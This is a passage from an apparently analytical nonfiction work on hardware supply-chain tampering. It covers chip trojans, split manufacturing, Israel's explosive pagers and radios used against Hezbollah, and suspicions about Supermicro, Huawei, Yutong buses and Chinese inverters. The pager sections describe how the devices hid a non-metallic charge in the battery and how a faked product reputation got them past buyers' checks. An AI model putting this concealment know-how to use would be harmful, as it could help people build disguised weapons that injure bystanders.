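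Flashbots suggests designing chips so that small trojans can't do much, for example by spreading important calculations over more gates. It also points out that infrared inspection conflicts with tamper resistance, because it needs the back of the chip exposed, which rules out the coatings and meshes that manufacturers use to keep intruders out. Someone inspecting their own chip can add a coating afterwards, but that doesn't help a remote user who has to rely on someone else's inspection.

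Publishing a chip's design would let outsiders look for trojans in it and give them something to compare the chip with. But an open design doesn't protect a chip by itself, as Leon3 and Ibex show. To make the comparison, buyers also need the final layout, and foundries rarely allow its release because it reveals details of their manufacturing process. OpenTitan, a project to build an open security chip, publishes much of its design but not the layout.

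The most advanced manufacturing process that Flashbots lists with openly available files has 130 nm features, while the industry has reached about 2 nm. Even moving from 130 to 28 nm can change a chip's cost twentyfold and its power use and speed five- to tenfold. Chips made with older processes are easier to inspect, so for now a buyer who wants a chip that is easy to check has to accept a slower one.

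As a compromise, a foundry could show the secret layout to a few inspectors, who would confirm that it matches the published design and that images of the chip match the layout. The public would then have to trust the inspectors, and the foundry would probably pick them. Flashbots also proposes assigning finished chips to inspectors and buyers at random, so that a manufacturer couldn't send an altered chip to a particular customer.

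### Trusted foundries and split manufacturing

The US Defense Department has tried to control who makes its most sensitive chips. Its Trusted Foundry programme began in 2004 with a contract for access to IBM's American factories. The department later accredited other companies for design, mask-making, packaging and testing, based on how they vet their staff and protect their buildings and files.

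This approach assumes that an accredited company's employees are honest and that outsiders can't get at its files. It doesn't prove that any particular chip is free of tampering. It also depends on the company staying in business and keeping up with the technology. In 2015 IBM handed its chip factories to GlobalFoundries, then owned by an Abu Dhabi state investment fund. GlobalFoundries stopped developing the most advanced processes in 2018, so customers who wanted the fastest chips had to go elsewhere, mainly to TSMC in Taiwan.

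Split manufacturing is meant to let a customer use an advanced foundry without fully trusting it. The foundry makes the transistors and perhaps the lowest layers of wiring, and a trusted factory adds the rest of the wiring. The foundry never sees the complete circuit, so it shouldn't know which transistors to alter. Becker and colleagues thought finding the right place for a trojan was the most important part of inserting one, which suggests hiding the wiring would help. IARPA, the American intelligence services' research agency, began funding work on split manufacturing in 2011.

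The method depends on the foundry being unable to work out the missing connections. But design software puts connected cells close together to keep the wires short, and researchers showed in 2013 that an attacker could use this to guess many of the connections. Designers can make guessing harder by moving cells around, though this makes the chip somewhat slower and larger. The trusted factory also has to align its wiring precisely with transistors made elsewhere. And a foundry could make the chips fail early without knowing what each transistor does.

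A buyer who accepts that some chips may be malicious could also have several do the same work and compare their answers. King and colleagues cite a theorem that a system needs 3m + 1 chips to withstand m malicious ones, so it takes four to guard against one. They thought this would often be too expensive and take too much power and space. The chips would also have to come from factories that the same attacker couldn't reach, and according to a 2005 Defense Department report, only 59 factories in the world could process the most modern wafers.

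## The exploding pagers and radios in Lebanon, 2014 to 2024

On 17 and 18 September 2024, thousands of pagers and two-way radios exploded in Lebanon and Syria. Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, had put explosives in them and sold them through front companies to Hezbollah, an Iranian-backed armed group that is also a Lebanese political party. The implant was big enough to make each pager bulky, unlike a chip trojan, which can hide among millions of gates. Hezbollah inspected the pagers when they arrived but found nothing, and was still handing them out seven months later.

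The main facts are well established. Reuters' *How Hezbollah was fooled into purchasing explosive pagers* describes photographs of a dismantled battery pack with the explosive inside, and Israel's prime minister has acknowledged the operation. But much of the detail comes from people who ran the operation and are proud of it.

### The radios

Israel had used rigged telephones against individuals before, as in 1996, when it killed the Hamas bomb-maker Yahya Ayyash with an explosive mobile phone, but the radios were meant for a whole army. Two retired Mossad officers, masked and using false names, described the operation in CBS News' *Israel's spy agency, Mossad, spent years orchestrating Hezbollah walkie-talkie, pager plots*. One of them, called Michael, said that Mossad made the radio's battery, with the explosive inside, at its own facility in Israel, and that Hezbollah bought more than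 16,000 of the radios. Shell companies hid the seller's identity. The price had to be attractive, but not low enough to make Hezbollah suspicious.

The radios carried the name of the Japanese company Icom and looked like a model it had stopped making in 2014. Icom had already warned customers about counterfeits, and said after the attack that it was highly unlikely to have made these radios. Anyone who wants a discontinued model has to buy from resellers, which suited a seller who wanted to hide where the radios came from.

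CBS News reported that the radios lay dormant for ten years, which would put the first sales in about 2014. The Washington Post dated the first sales to 2015 and reported that Israel used the radios to listen to Hezbollah for the next nine years, which would mean that only the explosives in them were dormant.

The radio fitted into the chest pocket of a combat vest, so a fighter would carry it in battle but probably not at home. Mossad wanted a device that Hezbollah's members would carry all the time, and in 2022 it began developing a pager.

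### A pager for one customer

Hassan Nasrallah, Hezbollah's leader, had repeatedly told his followers not to use mobile phones because Israel could track them. Pagers were safer in that respect, and Mossad maintains that even its own version couldn't track anyone. The second retired officer, Gabriel, called the pager "a very stupid device by nature" and said there was almost no way to tap it. Pagers protected Hezbollah from eavesdropping, but because they could receive messages, they could also receive a signal to explode.

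Hezbollah was already buying pagers from Gold Apollo, a Taiwanese company. Those pagers were too small for Mossad's purpose, so Mossad designed a larger model, the AR-924. Gabriel recalled that Mossad's director, David Barnea, was furious when he saw it and said nobody would buy anything so big and heavy. Gabriel took two weeks to change Barnea's mind. The advertisements then presented the AR-924 as a rugged, waterproof pager with a long battery life, which gave customers a reason for its size.

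Mossad made the pagers itself, so it did not need to intercept and alter another company's shipments. The CIA and the BND had also acted as suppliers, through Crypto AG. A shell company in Hungary helped Mossad get a licence to use Gold Apollo's name.

### Passing the buyer's checks

A former Israeli intelligence officer told Reuters that Hezbollah had serious procedures for checking what it bought. "You want to make sure that if they look, they find something," the officer said.

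When the pagers arrived in February 2024, Hezbollah put them through airport security scanners to check for explosives, and no alarm sounded. The charge and the part that set it off contained no metal, so neither stood out on an X-ray. Both were inside the sealed battery pack, which looked from the outside like the packs in thousands of other products.

In *More Details on Israel Sabotaging Hezbollah Pagers and Walkie-Talkies*, Schneier quotes a Washington Post report that Israeli officials believed Hezbollah had taken some of the pagers apart and perhaps X-rayed them. Someone who dismantles a pager will usually stop at the battery, because cutting into a lithium battery ruins it and can start a fire.

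Hezbollah couldn't compare the pagers with a clean copy, the way the NSA had compared the typewriters, because Mossad had made every AR-924 and any two would have looked alike.

The pagers' brand, Gold Apollo, was genuine. Its chairman, Hsu Ching-kuang, said that a former employee and her boss, whom he knew only as Tom, had approached him about three years before the attack. He allowed them to design their own products and sell them under his company's name. Hsu wasn't impressed by the AR-924, but he put pictures and a description of it on the company's website, where a cautious buyer would look. He said he knew nothing of the plot.

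Hezbollah also knew the saleswoman, who had been Gold Apollo's sales representative in the Middle East. In 2023 she explained to Hezbollah why a bigger pager with a bigger battery was better. Israeli officials and Gabriel all say that she did not know whom she was working for. They would have reason to say this to protect her even if it were untrue. But an honest seller would also have been useful to Mossad, because she could answer any question without lying.

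Accounts of the price differ. Gabriel said she offered the first batch free, as an upgrade. A person familiar with Hezbollah's internal investigation told Reuters that the seller started low and kept cutting the price until the group's procurement manager gave in.

The battery was harder to explain, because no such battery was on the market. Mossad's officers apparently invented a history for it. Reuters found that in September 2023 someone added the pager and its battery to the website of a supposed Hong Kong distributor that isn't in any Hong Kong register. Two online battery shops listed the battery later that year. People also discussed it on two internet forums, and one user praised its data sheet in April 2023, before it appeared on the distributor's site. The shops and websites disappeared after the attack, but archived copies survive.

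Only the scans and any dismantling tested the pager itself. The other checks relied on its reputation. The website, shops and forum users that supported that reputation seemed independent, but the same people were probably behind all of them.

### The battery that ran down too quickly

At some point, Hezbollah noticed that the pager batteries were draining faster than they should. Mroue and El Deeb (2025) report in *Survivors of Israel’s pager attack on Hezbollah last year struggle to recover* that some members complained about the pager's size and others stopped using it because the battery died quickly or got hot.

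The battery pack weighed 35 grams, but the explosive and its wrapping took up about a third of the volume. Two battery experts told Reuters that the pack therefore held only a fraction of the energy expected for its weight. One of them, Paul Christensen of Newcastle University, described "a significant amount of unaccounted-for mass".

A simple test could have revealed this. Suppose that an ordinary pack of this type stores 0.2 watt-hours of energy per gram. One weighing 35 grams should then hold

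35 × 0.2 = 7 watt-hours

If a third of the pack isn't battery, it holds only about

7 × 2/3 ≈ 4.7 watt-hours

A technician could measure the lost capacity by charging the battery fully, draining it at a steady half a watt, and timing how long it lasts. The ordinary pack would run for 14 hours and the altered one for just over nine. Battery life in daily use would also fall by a third. If a pager with the ordinary pack lasted the 85 days promised on the distributor's website, one with the altered pack would last about 57.

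These are round numbers, and the real pack may have held less. Even so, a shortfall of a third is much larger than the usual difference of a few per cent between good batteries of the same type.

The technician would have to compare the battery's capacity with its weight as well as its label, because the seller writes the label. Anyone can test other companies' lithium batteries to find out how much energy a gram normally stores, so the technician doesn't need an untampered AR-924 for comparison. The test also leaves the battery intact, whereas inspecting a chip with an electron microscope destroys the chip.

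A low result would have shown Hezbollah which part to cut open, though it wouldn't have proved that the pager was dangerous. Cheap batteries often hold less charge than they should, and a thick casing adds weight. The group instead seems to have concluded that it had bought a poor battery, much as engineers at Natanz could blame broken centrifuges on a bad design. A Hezbollah official told Mroue and El Deeb that an internal investigation blamed the purchase on negligence and cleared the group's officials of working for Israel.

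### Suspicion in August

At least one member did become suspicious. Yoav Gallant, Israel's defence minister at the time of the attack, described what happened next in an interview in early 2025, but the military censor held back that part of the interview until 28 September 2026.

According to Gallant, Israel learned in the first week of August 2024 that someone in Hezbollah was suspicious of the pagers, and killed him. The Jerusalem Post's *Censorship of Mossad Hezbollah pager mission lifted, new details revealed* reports that another man died with him, and that Israel named the other man as the target so that the first man's death would look incidental. Iran then sent an X-ray machine to examine the pagers. Israel bombed the machine and hit other targets at the same time to hide its real target.

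Israel then learned that someone was already examining some of the pagers. According to Ynet's *New details reveal how Israel protected Hezbollah pager operation after suspicions emerged* (2026), Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said in April 2025 that Israel had learned in the third week of September 2024 that Hezbollah had sent three pagers to Iran. The attack came that Tuesday, so the government had at most a few days to decide. Gallant said Israel had to set off the pagers or risk losing them.

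Gallant and Netanyahu are bitter rivals, so their agreement on the outline makes it more believable. No Hezbollah or Iranian source has confirmed the killing or what the examiners in Iran found. Hezbollah was still giving pagers to its members hours before the devices exploded, so the group as a whole didn't act on whatever that member suspected.

The accounts came out in connection with a film, *Paging Hezbollah*. Bogen (2026) gives reasons to be cautious about the film in *Mossad secrets or Netanyahu propaganda?*. Its publicity campaign began about a week and a half before an Israeli election, and its second half deals almost entirely with Netanyahu's decisions. Nobody has disclosed who paid for the film, and the production company doesn't appear to be registered anywhere. Gallant also has his own interest in the story. He says that on 11 October 2023, days after the Hamas attack on Israel,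 he wanted to use the rigged devices against Hezbollah and Netanyahu cancelled the plan.

That plan must have relied on the radios, since the pagers hadn't yet been delivered. Gallant described the radios as the main operation. They outnumbered the pagers several times over, and each held several times as much explosive. Israel set off the radios on 18 September because it expected Hezbollah to check all its equipment after the pagers exploded. By Gallant's account, the overwhelming majority of the radios were in warehouses at the time. If he is right, setting off the pagers first lost Israel most of the effect of a weapon that had stayed secret for about ten years.

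### The explosions

At about 3:30 p.m. on 17 September, pagers started beeping all over Lebanon. Mossad had tested different ringtones to find one that sounded urgent, and had found that people took an average of seven seconds to answer a pager. Survivors told Mroue and El Deeb that the screen showed the word "Error" and then an instruction to press OK.

Sources disagree about what set off each pager. The Washington Post reported that Mossad could detonate a pager with a signal, or the user could detonate it by pressing two buttons to read an encrypted message, which took both hands. But some survivors said their pagers exploded when they picked them up, whether or not they pressed anything, and videos show others exploding in people's pockets.

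It isn't clear how many went off either. Gabriel said that Hezbollah's members were carrying about 5,000. The Hezbollah official gave Mroue and El Deeb a lower figure, saying that the group had ordered 15,000, that 8,000 had arrived, and that nearly half of those had reached its members. A few days after the attack, Hezbollah warned Turkish authorities, who intercepted others on their way to Lebanon.

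### The dead and injured

The most complete count comes from Lebanon's health ministry, which The New Arab quotes:

| | Killed | Injured |
|---|---|---|
| Pagers, 17 September | 12 | more than 2,750 |
| Radios, 18 September | 30 | more than 750 |
| Total | 42 | more than 3,500 |

The radios injured far fewer people than the pagers but killed a larger share of those they hit, about 4% compared with 0.4%. This fits Gallant's statement that the radios held more explosive.

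Earlier totals are lower, partly because some victims died later. Independent experts reported 32 dead and 3,250 injured, with about 500 severe eye injuries, in a statement published on 19 September by the UN's human rights office (OHCHR, 2024). Volker Türk, speaking to the Security Council as head of that office, reported at least 37 dead and more than 3,400 injured (*Disrespect for international law is a matter of international peace and security*). The highest estimate is at least 59 dead and roughly 4,500 injured. Cregor (2026), in *How Israel assassinated the Hezbollah operative who uncovered the pager plot*, attributes it to later reports cited by Israeli media but doesn't say who counted the casualties.

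Nobody has established how many of the victims were civilians. The ministry's count for the first day includes two children and two health workers. Amnesty International counted at least four civilians among the first 37 dead, and other sources say 12. Hezbollah has acknowledged most of the dead and injured were its fighters or personnel, but "personnel" can include staff at the hospitals, schools and charities it runs. Lebanon's foreign minister said most people with pagers were administrators and other civilians. An unnamed Hezbollah official said injuries had put 1,500 fighters out of action. That is fewer than half of the injured, though other fighters may have had lighter wounds.

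Some victims were relatives of the pagers' owners. Sarah Jaffal, who was 21, heard a family member's pager buzzing in the kitchen and picked it up. She told Mroue and El Deeb that it exploded before she could respond to the message. She lost an eye and four fingers, and had 45 operations in the following nine months. Hussein Dheini, aged 12, picked up his father's pager and lost an eye, parts of his fingers and the tip of his nose. A preacher blinded by his own pager said his two young daughters used to play with it. Hezbollah's association for the wounded put the reporters in touch with these survivors, so they aren't a random sample, but no minders attended the interviews.

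### Was it an indiscriminate attack?

The laws of war require attackers to aim only at fighters and military objects, a rule called distinction. A second rule, proportionality, forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage.

Critics say nobody could have applied these rules to thousands of simultaneous explosions. Amnesty International argued that the planners couldn't verify who would be near each device or whether only fighters had received the devices, and called for a war crimes investigation. In *A New Kind of War is Unfolding in Lebanon*, Fakih (2024) wrote for Human Rights Watch that turning pagers into weapons may be a war crime. The philosopher Michael Walzer, who wrote a standard work on just war, objected that the targets were at home or in public places and weren't fighting at the time.

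INSS (2024), an Israeli security institute, replied to Walzer that the attack was one of the most "targeted" a state could make on a force living among civilians. Israeli security officials say they sold the pagers only to Hezbollah. Gabriel said that when the advertisements attracted other customers, Mossad quoted them high prices to put them off. He also said Mossad had tested the charge on dummies to make sure it would hurt the person holding the pager but not the person next to him.

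Just Security's *Israel’s Pager Operation*, an early 2025 defence of the attack, cites a video in which a pager explodes on a man in the fruit section of a shop. None of the twelve adults and two children nearby was injured. The article also counts 12 civilian deaths in 3,000 explosions, a rate of 0.4%. It assumes charges of one to three grams, whereas Reuters's Lebanese source said six.

Keeping the charge small protects people standing near the pager, but not a child who picks it up. The article mentioned only one such case, a girl who died taking a beeping pager to her father, and said that no evidence of other civilian injuries had emerged. Mroue and El Deeb reported several more cases that August.

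Amichai Cohen and Yuval Shany, two Israeli law professors, took a more cautious position in Articles of War's *Well, it Depends* (2024). Hezbollah had about 30,000 fighters and 20,000 reservists but, by their figures, only 5,000 new pagers, so they inferred that it had given most of the pagers to valuable military members. They thought that if Israeli officials had believed this in good faith, the attack was probably proportionate, given what Israel gained. The attack destroyed Hezbollah's communications and forced its leaders to meet in person, where the air force could bomb them.

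Cohen and Shany also considered the possibility that the planners had expected civilians to have 5 to 10% of the pagers, which would mean 250 to 500 people. They compared this to a missile that misses its target 5 to 10% of the time, which armies may still lawfully fire. The comparison is weaker if Israel could have found out that particular pagers were going to hospital staff, because a missile's errors are random. They also argued that bystanders had some protection because most pagers exploded only when someone tried to read the message, but this is hard to reconcile with what the survivors later said.

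### Was it a banned booby-trap?

A separate treaty on mines and booby-traps, which Israel has joined, bans some weapons no matter how carefully an army aims them. Article 7(2) prohibits booby-traps and similar devices "in the form of apparently harmless portable objects" that are specifically designed and built to contain explosives. Türk relied on this rule when he condemned the attack, according to JusticeInfo's *UN condemns Lebanon device blasts as violation of international law*.

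The treaty defines a booby-trap as something that "functions unexpectedly when a person disturbs or approaches" a harmless-looking object or does something apparently safe. According to an analysis that Just Security published soon after the attack, "when" refers only to time, and the French and Spanish texts support this reading. A pager that explodes while its owner is carrying it would then qualify, even if an outside signal sets it off rather than the victim. The United States reads Article 7(2) as banning mass-produced booby-traps but not ones that soldiers improvise in the field. Mossad spent years designing its pagers and made thousands, so according to the analysis, there is a strong basis for concluding that Israel broke the rule.

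The defence depends mostly on the words "apparently harmless". A draft from the 1970s made an exception for military equipment and supplies, but the final treaty left it out. Gary Pattison, a Canadian military lawyer, argues in *Booby-traps and "Apparently Harmless" Portable Objects* (Articles of War, 2025) that the phrase still implies the exception. On his reading, the ban covers devices made to look like civilian objects, such as cameras or pens, but not ones made to look like military equipment. Cohen and Shany interpret the rule similarly, and suggest that Hezbollah's pagers were military equipment because it bought them for military communications.

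Mossad's cover story makes that argument harder to make. To convince Hezbollah, Mossad presented the AR-924 as an ordinary commercial product, with a civilian brand, online shops and advertisements that attracted other customers. But it made sure only Hezbollah could buy one. Pattison accepts that objects used by both soldiers and civilians are difficult cases that depend on the facts.

Even if Israel broke the treaty, its officials didn't necessarily commit a crime. When Israel joined, it declared that the treaty's criminal penalties would apply only to someone who meant to kill or seriously injure a person and knew, or should have known, that the person was a civilian. Türk also said that violence intended to spread terror among civilians is a war crime. Michael told CBS News that people in Lebanon were afraid to turn on their air conditioners the next day, but a prosecutor would have to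 prove that Israel intended to cause that fear.

Thirteen Lebanese people sued Gold Apollo in Taiwan. A court dismissed the case in early 2026 because their documents didn't meet the requirements of Taiwanese law.

### From denial to a golden pager

A few days after the explosions, Israel's president, Isaac Herzog, denied any Israeli involvement. L'Orient Today notes that Netanyahu acknowledged Israel's role about two months later, so Cregor's September 2026 article was out of date when it said Israel had never acknowledged it. Netanyahu has since given President Trump a golden pager, and he and Barnea both appear in *Paging Hezbollah*.

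Intelligence services rarely discuss their methods this freely, but Mossad had little left to protect, since nobody would buy another AR-924. Talking may even have helped it, because Michael could say that Mossad had moved on to "the next thing" and that its enemies would have to keep guessing what it was. Within days of the attack, Iran's Revolutionary Guards had stopped using all communication devices and begun inspecting them.

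In an essay that Schneier quotes, the hardware designer Bunnie wrote that spy agencies had probably thought of exploding batteries long before the operation but held back because weaker enemies could easily copy the idea. He warned that criminal gangs and dishonest battery factories could now copy it, and wanted governments to make it a crime to turn everyday objects into bombs.

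## Accusations against foreign-made equipment, 2018 to 2026

Governments that buy foreign servers, mobile network equipment and solar inverters rarely have evidence of tampering as clear as the exploding pagers. Since 2018, American and European officials have suspected Chinese manufacturers of building hidden access into their products, and China, Russia and Iran have made similar accusations about Western products. Nobody has publicly shown a deliberate implant in any of these cases, but several governments have banned suppliers because of these suspicions.

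### The Supermicro allegation

In October 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek alleged that the Chinese military had planted a chip on server boards made by subcontractors in China for Supermicro, an American company. According to the allegations summarised in *China’s Military Reportedly Snuck Spy Chips Onto Hardware* (Meyer, 2018), the chip was added during manufacture and disguised as a signal conditioning coupler, a small, ordinary part. Security testers reportedly found it in 2015 when they examined servers from Elemental, a video-compression company that Amazon was about to buy, and Apple reportedly found chips on its own boards the same year. Supermicro servers had reportedly also gone to Defense Department data centres and the CIA's drone operations. The magazine's 17 unnamed sources included six current and former national security officials, three people at Apple and two at Amazon's cloud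 business.

The supposed target was the management controller, the small computer inside a server that Hudson's prototype also attacked. Administrators use it to restart a server or reinstall its operating system remotely, so anyone who controls it controls the server. On Light Blue Touchpaper, Markettos noted that the magazine's picture showed the chip in a space meant for a spare memory chip, next to the wires that carry the controller's firmware. The controller apparently didn't check signatures on that firmware. It also had an option to fetch its operating system over the network, and if that option was on, an implant might only have had to redirect it to the attacker's server.

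The security researcher Nicholas Weaver (2018) also thought the attack was plausible, and in *The China SuperMicro Hack* he expected independent confirmation "within a few weeks". Bloomberg had reported that the chips reached almost 30 companies. To confirm the attack, only one of them had to find an altered server and give it to a security firm, but nobody has publicly done so.

The denials were unusually specific. Apple (2018) stated that it had never found malicious chips, had never contacted the FBI about any and was under no gag order. It guessed that the reporters had confused their story with a 2016 incident, when it found an infected driver on one Supermicro server in a laboratory and judged it accidental. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that neither the US Department of Homeland Security nor Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had reason to doubt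 the companies' statements. That is weaker than a finding that nothing happened, but a listed company that lies to its investors about something this serious risks prosecution, and Weaver thought the strength of the denials was a good reason to be sceptical about the story.

Joe FitzPatrick, a hardware security teacher and one of the few people Bloomberg named, also distanced himself from the story. He had explained to a reporter how implants could work in theory, and was uneasy when the published account matched his examples so closely. A year later, in *The Big Hack* on his site Securing Hardware, he still thought there was some truth behind the story but that the reporters hadn't connected the facts properly.

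Supermicro hired an outside firm to look for the chip. In a letter to customers, Supermicro (2018) reported that the firm had tested a "representative sample" of boards, including the type in the magazine's picture, and found nothing malicious. Menn (2018), in *Super Micro says review found no malicious chips in motherboards*, identified the firm as Nardello & Co and added that it had examined software and design files.

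As Engadget (2018) pointed out, spies could have altered only particular units in a batch. Supermicro's letter didn't give the number of boards tested, so the result is hard to interpret. Suppose the auditors examined 100. If one board in ten had the chip, the chance that none of the 100 had it would be 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about one in 38,000. If one in 1,000 had it, the chance would be 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. The audit is therefore good evidence against widespread tampering but poor evidence against tampering with a few boards sent to chosen customers.

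In February 2021 Bloomberg published a second report, based largely on 14 former law enforcement and intelligence officials. Schneier's *Chinese Supply-Chain Attack on Computer Systems* quotes the report's claim that the FBI had begun monitoring a small group of Supermicro workers in about 2012. The trade publication DCD lists two other incidents. In 2010 the Pentagon supposedly found thousands of servers sending network data to China, and something similar happened to Intel in 2014.

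Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon incident involved malicious code in the chips that start up the machine, although DCD attributes it to secret chips. Bloomberg traced the Intel breach to a download from a Supermicro update site. Neither attack would have needed an extra part on the board, so even if both happened, they do little to confirm the 2018 story. Supermicro (2021) replied that an Intel employee had once raised a concern that it couldn't verify, and that it had long since replaced the update site with a more secure one. It also quoted the NSA, which could not confirm that the incident Bloomberg described had occurred.

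Hackett (2021) objected in *Bloomberg's 'big hack' sequel only raises more questions* that the new report still relied heavily on anonymous or second-hand sources. One security executive told Bloomberg that the US Air Force had briefed him about the chip and that someone had designed it into the board, but his account was second-hand because it came from a briefing.

No one has publicly produced a tampered board, which counts against Bloomberg's story. Supermicro's customers had good reason to search their servers, and researchers could buy used boards. Schneier (2018), in *That Bloomberg Supply-Chain-Hack Story*, argued that if anyone had put chips on boards in large numbers, a photograph would already have appeared, and that spies have easier ways to get into such equipment.

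Altered boards could exist even though none has been made public, because governments sometimes keep such finds secret. The United States waited eight years before it showed the Thing in public. According to DCD's summary of the 2021 report, American officials left many suspect servers in place to avoid alerting China. But secrecy can explain the lack of a public example only if nearly all the altered boards were in government hands or there were very few of them, and the 2018 story described dozens of affected companies. A small, targeted operation remains possible, but the one Bloomberg described probably didn't happen.

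Bloomberg has never retracted either report. China denied the accusations, according to *SuperMicro supply chain breach (since 2010)*, a case summary from the NATO-affiliated research centre CCDCOE. Supermicro moved manufacturing out of China because its customers were worried. Some American agencies kept buying its servers, reportedly for unclassified work.

### Huawei's source code

The accusation against Huawei, the Chinese maker of telephone network equipment, was harder to test than the one against Supermicro, which could invite outsiders to look for a particular chip. In February 2020 American officials told the *Wall Street Journal* that Huawei could secretly enter mobile networks through the connections that operators provide for police wiretaps. The officials published no evidence, and Huawei denied the accusation.

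By then Britain had been inspecting Huawei's equipment for more than nine years. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury in 2010. Huawei owned it, but its permanent staff needed British security clearance, and from 2014 the head of Britain's cyber security agency chaired its oversight board. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* (2019), the centre had 38 staff at the end of 2018. That year they completed 39 product evaluations and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues.

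HCSEC's staff read source code, the text programmers write, but network equipment runs a binary, the machine instructions that build tools produce from it. To check that the two matched, HCSEC wanted to build its own binary from the source code and compare it with Huawei's. In 2018 it couldn't do this on any useful scale. Huawei's build computers contained leftovers from earlier projects, and some of its tools could produce different output from the same source. Components that appeared to have the same version number differed significantly.

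HCSEC therefore couldn't be confident that it had examined the code running in British networks. Tom's Hardware's *UK Report* describes the concern that Huawei could have given the inspectors a clean version and its customers one with a backdoor. Disorganised engineering would also produce a mismatch between the inspected and deployed code, and the NCSC did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects.

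That judgement is hard to check from the flaws alone. The CIA and the BND wanted weaknesses in Crypto AG's machines that would look like mistakes, and a service with influence over Huawei might want the same. But spies from other countries could also exploit flaws caused by careless programming. The NCSC mainly complained about "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's engineering, which put networks at risk whoever was to blame.

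Huawei promised to spend $2 billion over five years on improving its software. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021) records that in 2020 Huawei supplied eight product builds whose source code the inspectors could link to the delivered software, and that it fixed all the vulnerabilities HCSEC had reported. But the board found no overall improvement in quality. Matching the source code to the delivered software also doesn't show that a product is safe, because the source code itself can contain vulnerabilities.

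In July 2020 the British government announced that operators would have to remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. It acted after the United States tightened its export rules, because the National Cyber Security Centre feared that the change would prevent it from giving enough assurance about some Huawei products. No inspector had found a backdoor. A 2022 legal order made the removal binding.

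### Updates as a way in

In summer 2025 Ruter, Oslo's public transport operator, tested two electric buses in a disused mine, where mobile networks couldn't interfere. One was a new bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong, and the other was a three-year-old bus from the Dutch manufacturer VDL. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that the Yutong bus received software updates through a Romanian SIM card, and that this connection reached the system controlling its battery and power supply. Ruter concluded that the manufacturer could "in theory" stop the bus. The VDL bus couldn't receive remote updates at all. Neither bus's cameras were connected to the internet.

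Some news coverage went further than Ruter's findings. electrive's *Cybersecurity gaps in Norwegian Yutong buses?* (2025) cites a German outlet's claim that the investigation had shown someone in China could control and stop 850 buses. Ruter had tested one Yutong bus and found a possible way to stop it, but did not report that anyone had used it. According to ScandAsia, Yutong had legitimate access to the power system for maintenance, and Ruter stressed that it had found no evidence of misuse.

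Yutong called remote control "technically impossible". Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations* reports that the company says it sends updates only with the operator's approval, and that these don't affect the vehicle's controls. That is hard to reconcile with the access Ruter found. Requiring approval also protects the operator only if the bus itself rejects unapproved updates.

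A backdoor is a way into a device that someone has hidden from its owner. A remote-update function is also a way in, but the manufacturer discloses it, often as a selling point. A deliberately hidden backdoor is evidence of bad intent and an update function usually has an innocent purpose, but both can give the manufacturer the same power over the device.

In a typical update, the device contacts the manufacturer's server, downloads new firmware, checks its digital signature and installs it. The signature proves that someone with the manufacturer's key approved the firmware, not that the firmware is harmless. The manufacturer could therefore send code that disables the device, by choice or under government order, and so could a thief who had stolen the key. Inspecting today's firmware reveals little about next month's, which may not exist yet. Juniper's customers received altered firmware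 through the company's normal releases.

Closing a backdoor by cutting off updates also cuts off security fixes, so Ruter chose to control the connection instead. The bus has only one link to its critical systems, so the operator can isolate the bus fairly easily. Ruter is also adding equipment that delays incoming signals, which gives its staff time to examine an update before it reaches the bus. Ruter expects the connection to become harder to control as buses get driver-assistance systems and manufacturers connect more of their parts.

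A company can misuse such access without spying. In November 2024, some owners of solar inverters from the Chinese company Deye, including some in the United States, found that their equipment had stopped working and displayed a message that its use wasn't allowed in their country. The cause was apparently a dispute over who could sell the inverters where.

### Modems missing from the documents

An inverter converts the direct current from solar panels into the alternating current the grid uses. Many inverters have a disclosed connection for maintenance, and utilities usually put a firewall in front of it. In May 2025, Reuters' *Rogue communication devices found in Chinese solar power inverters* reported that American experts had also found communication equipment that the product documents didn't mention. Its two unnamed sources said the equipment could let someone bypass the firewalls.

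One source told Reuters that inspectors had also found cellular radios in batteries from several Chinese suppliers, but Reuters couldn't establish how many inverters and batteries the inspectors had examined. Schneier (2025), in *Communications Backdoor in Chinese Power Inverters*, called the Reuters article "short on fact and long on innuendo". The trade magazine pv magazine (2025) couldn't verify the report.

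An undocumented radio is more suspicious than an undocumented resistor, but it doesn't prove sabotage. A manufacturer might use one circuit board for several models and leave an unneeded modem in place, or write a poor manual. An investigator would want to know whether the radio had power and a working SIM card, which server it contacted and whether it could send commands to the inverter, but none of this is public.

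Officials worry despite the thin evidence because the possible damage is large. DW quotes an estimate that control of about 10 gigawatts would be enough to seriously disrupt Europe's grid. At 10 kilowatts each, that is a million household inverters. An attacker would have to switch them off at nearly the same time, and might be able to do so through a manufacturer's ordinary update system, without any secret radio. DW knew of no case in which anyone had used Chinese inverters to shut down part of a European grid. Lithuania has nevertheless passed a law to block Chinese remote access, disclosed or not, to larger solar, wind and storage installations.

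ZPMC, a Chinese state-owned company, built about 80% of the cranes that load and unload ships in American ports. In 2024 congressional investigators reported that some of these cranes had cellular modems that weren't in the ports' contracts. The modems appeared to collect maintenance data, and at least some ports knew about them but hadn't asked for them. As with the inverters, the concern was that the modems could be used to bypass a port's firewall.

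ZPMC denied that its cranes were a security risk, and the American port authorities' association said it knew of no breach involving them. The evidence is better than for the inverters because a public investigation described the modems and named the manufacturer, but it doesn't show what anyone intended to do with the modems. In February 2024 the Coast Guard ordered ports with Chinese cranes to take extra security measures, but didn't make the details public.

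### Suspicions of Western equipment

China has also acted against foreign suppliers without publishing much evidence. In May 2023 its internet regulator barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying chips from Micron, an American manufacturer, citing serious security problems that it didn't describe. In October 2024 the Cybersecurity Association of China, an industry body with close government ties, accused Intel of building a backdoor into its processors. It pointed to the Management Engine, a small separate processor that Intel's remote maintenance tools rely on. Intel openly sells those tools, so this dispute, like the one over the buses, is largely about a known function. Chinese regulators have since questioned Nvidia about its AI chips.

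Russia's accusation against Apple came with better technical evidence. In June 2023 its security service, the FSB, said that spyware had infected thousands of iPhones, and accused Apple of cooperating with the NSA. Apple replied that it had never worked with any government to put a backdoor in its products. Kaspersky, a Russian security company, had found spyware on its own employees' iPhones and published its analysis.

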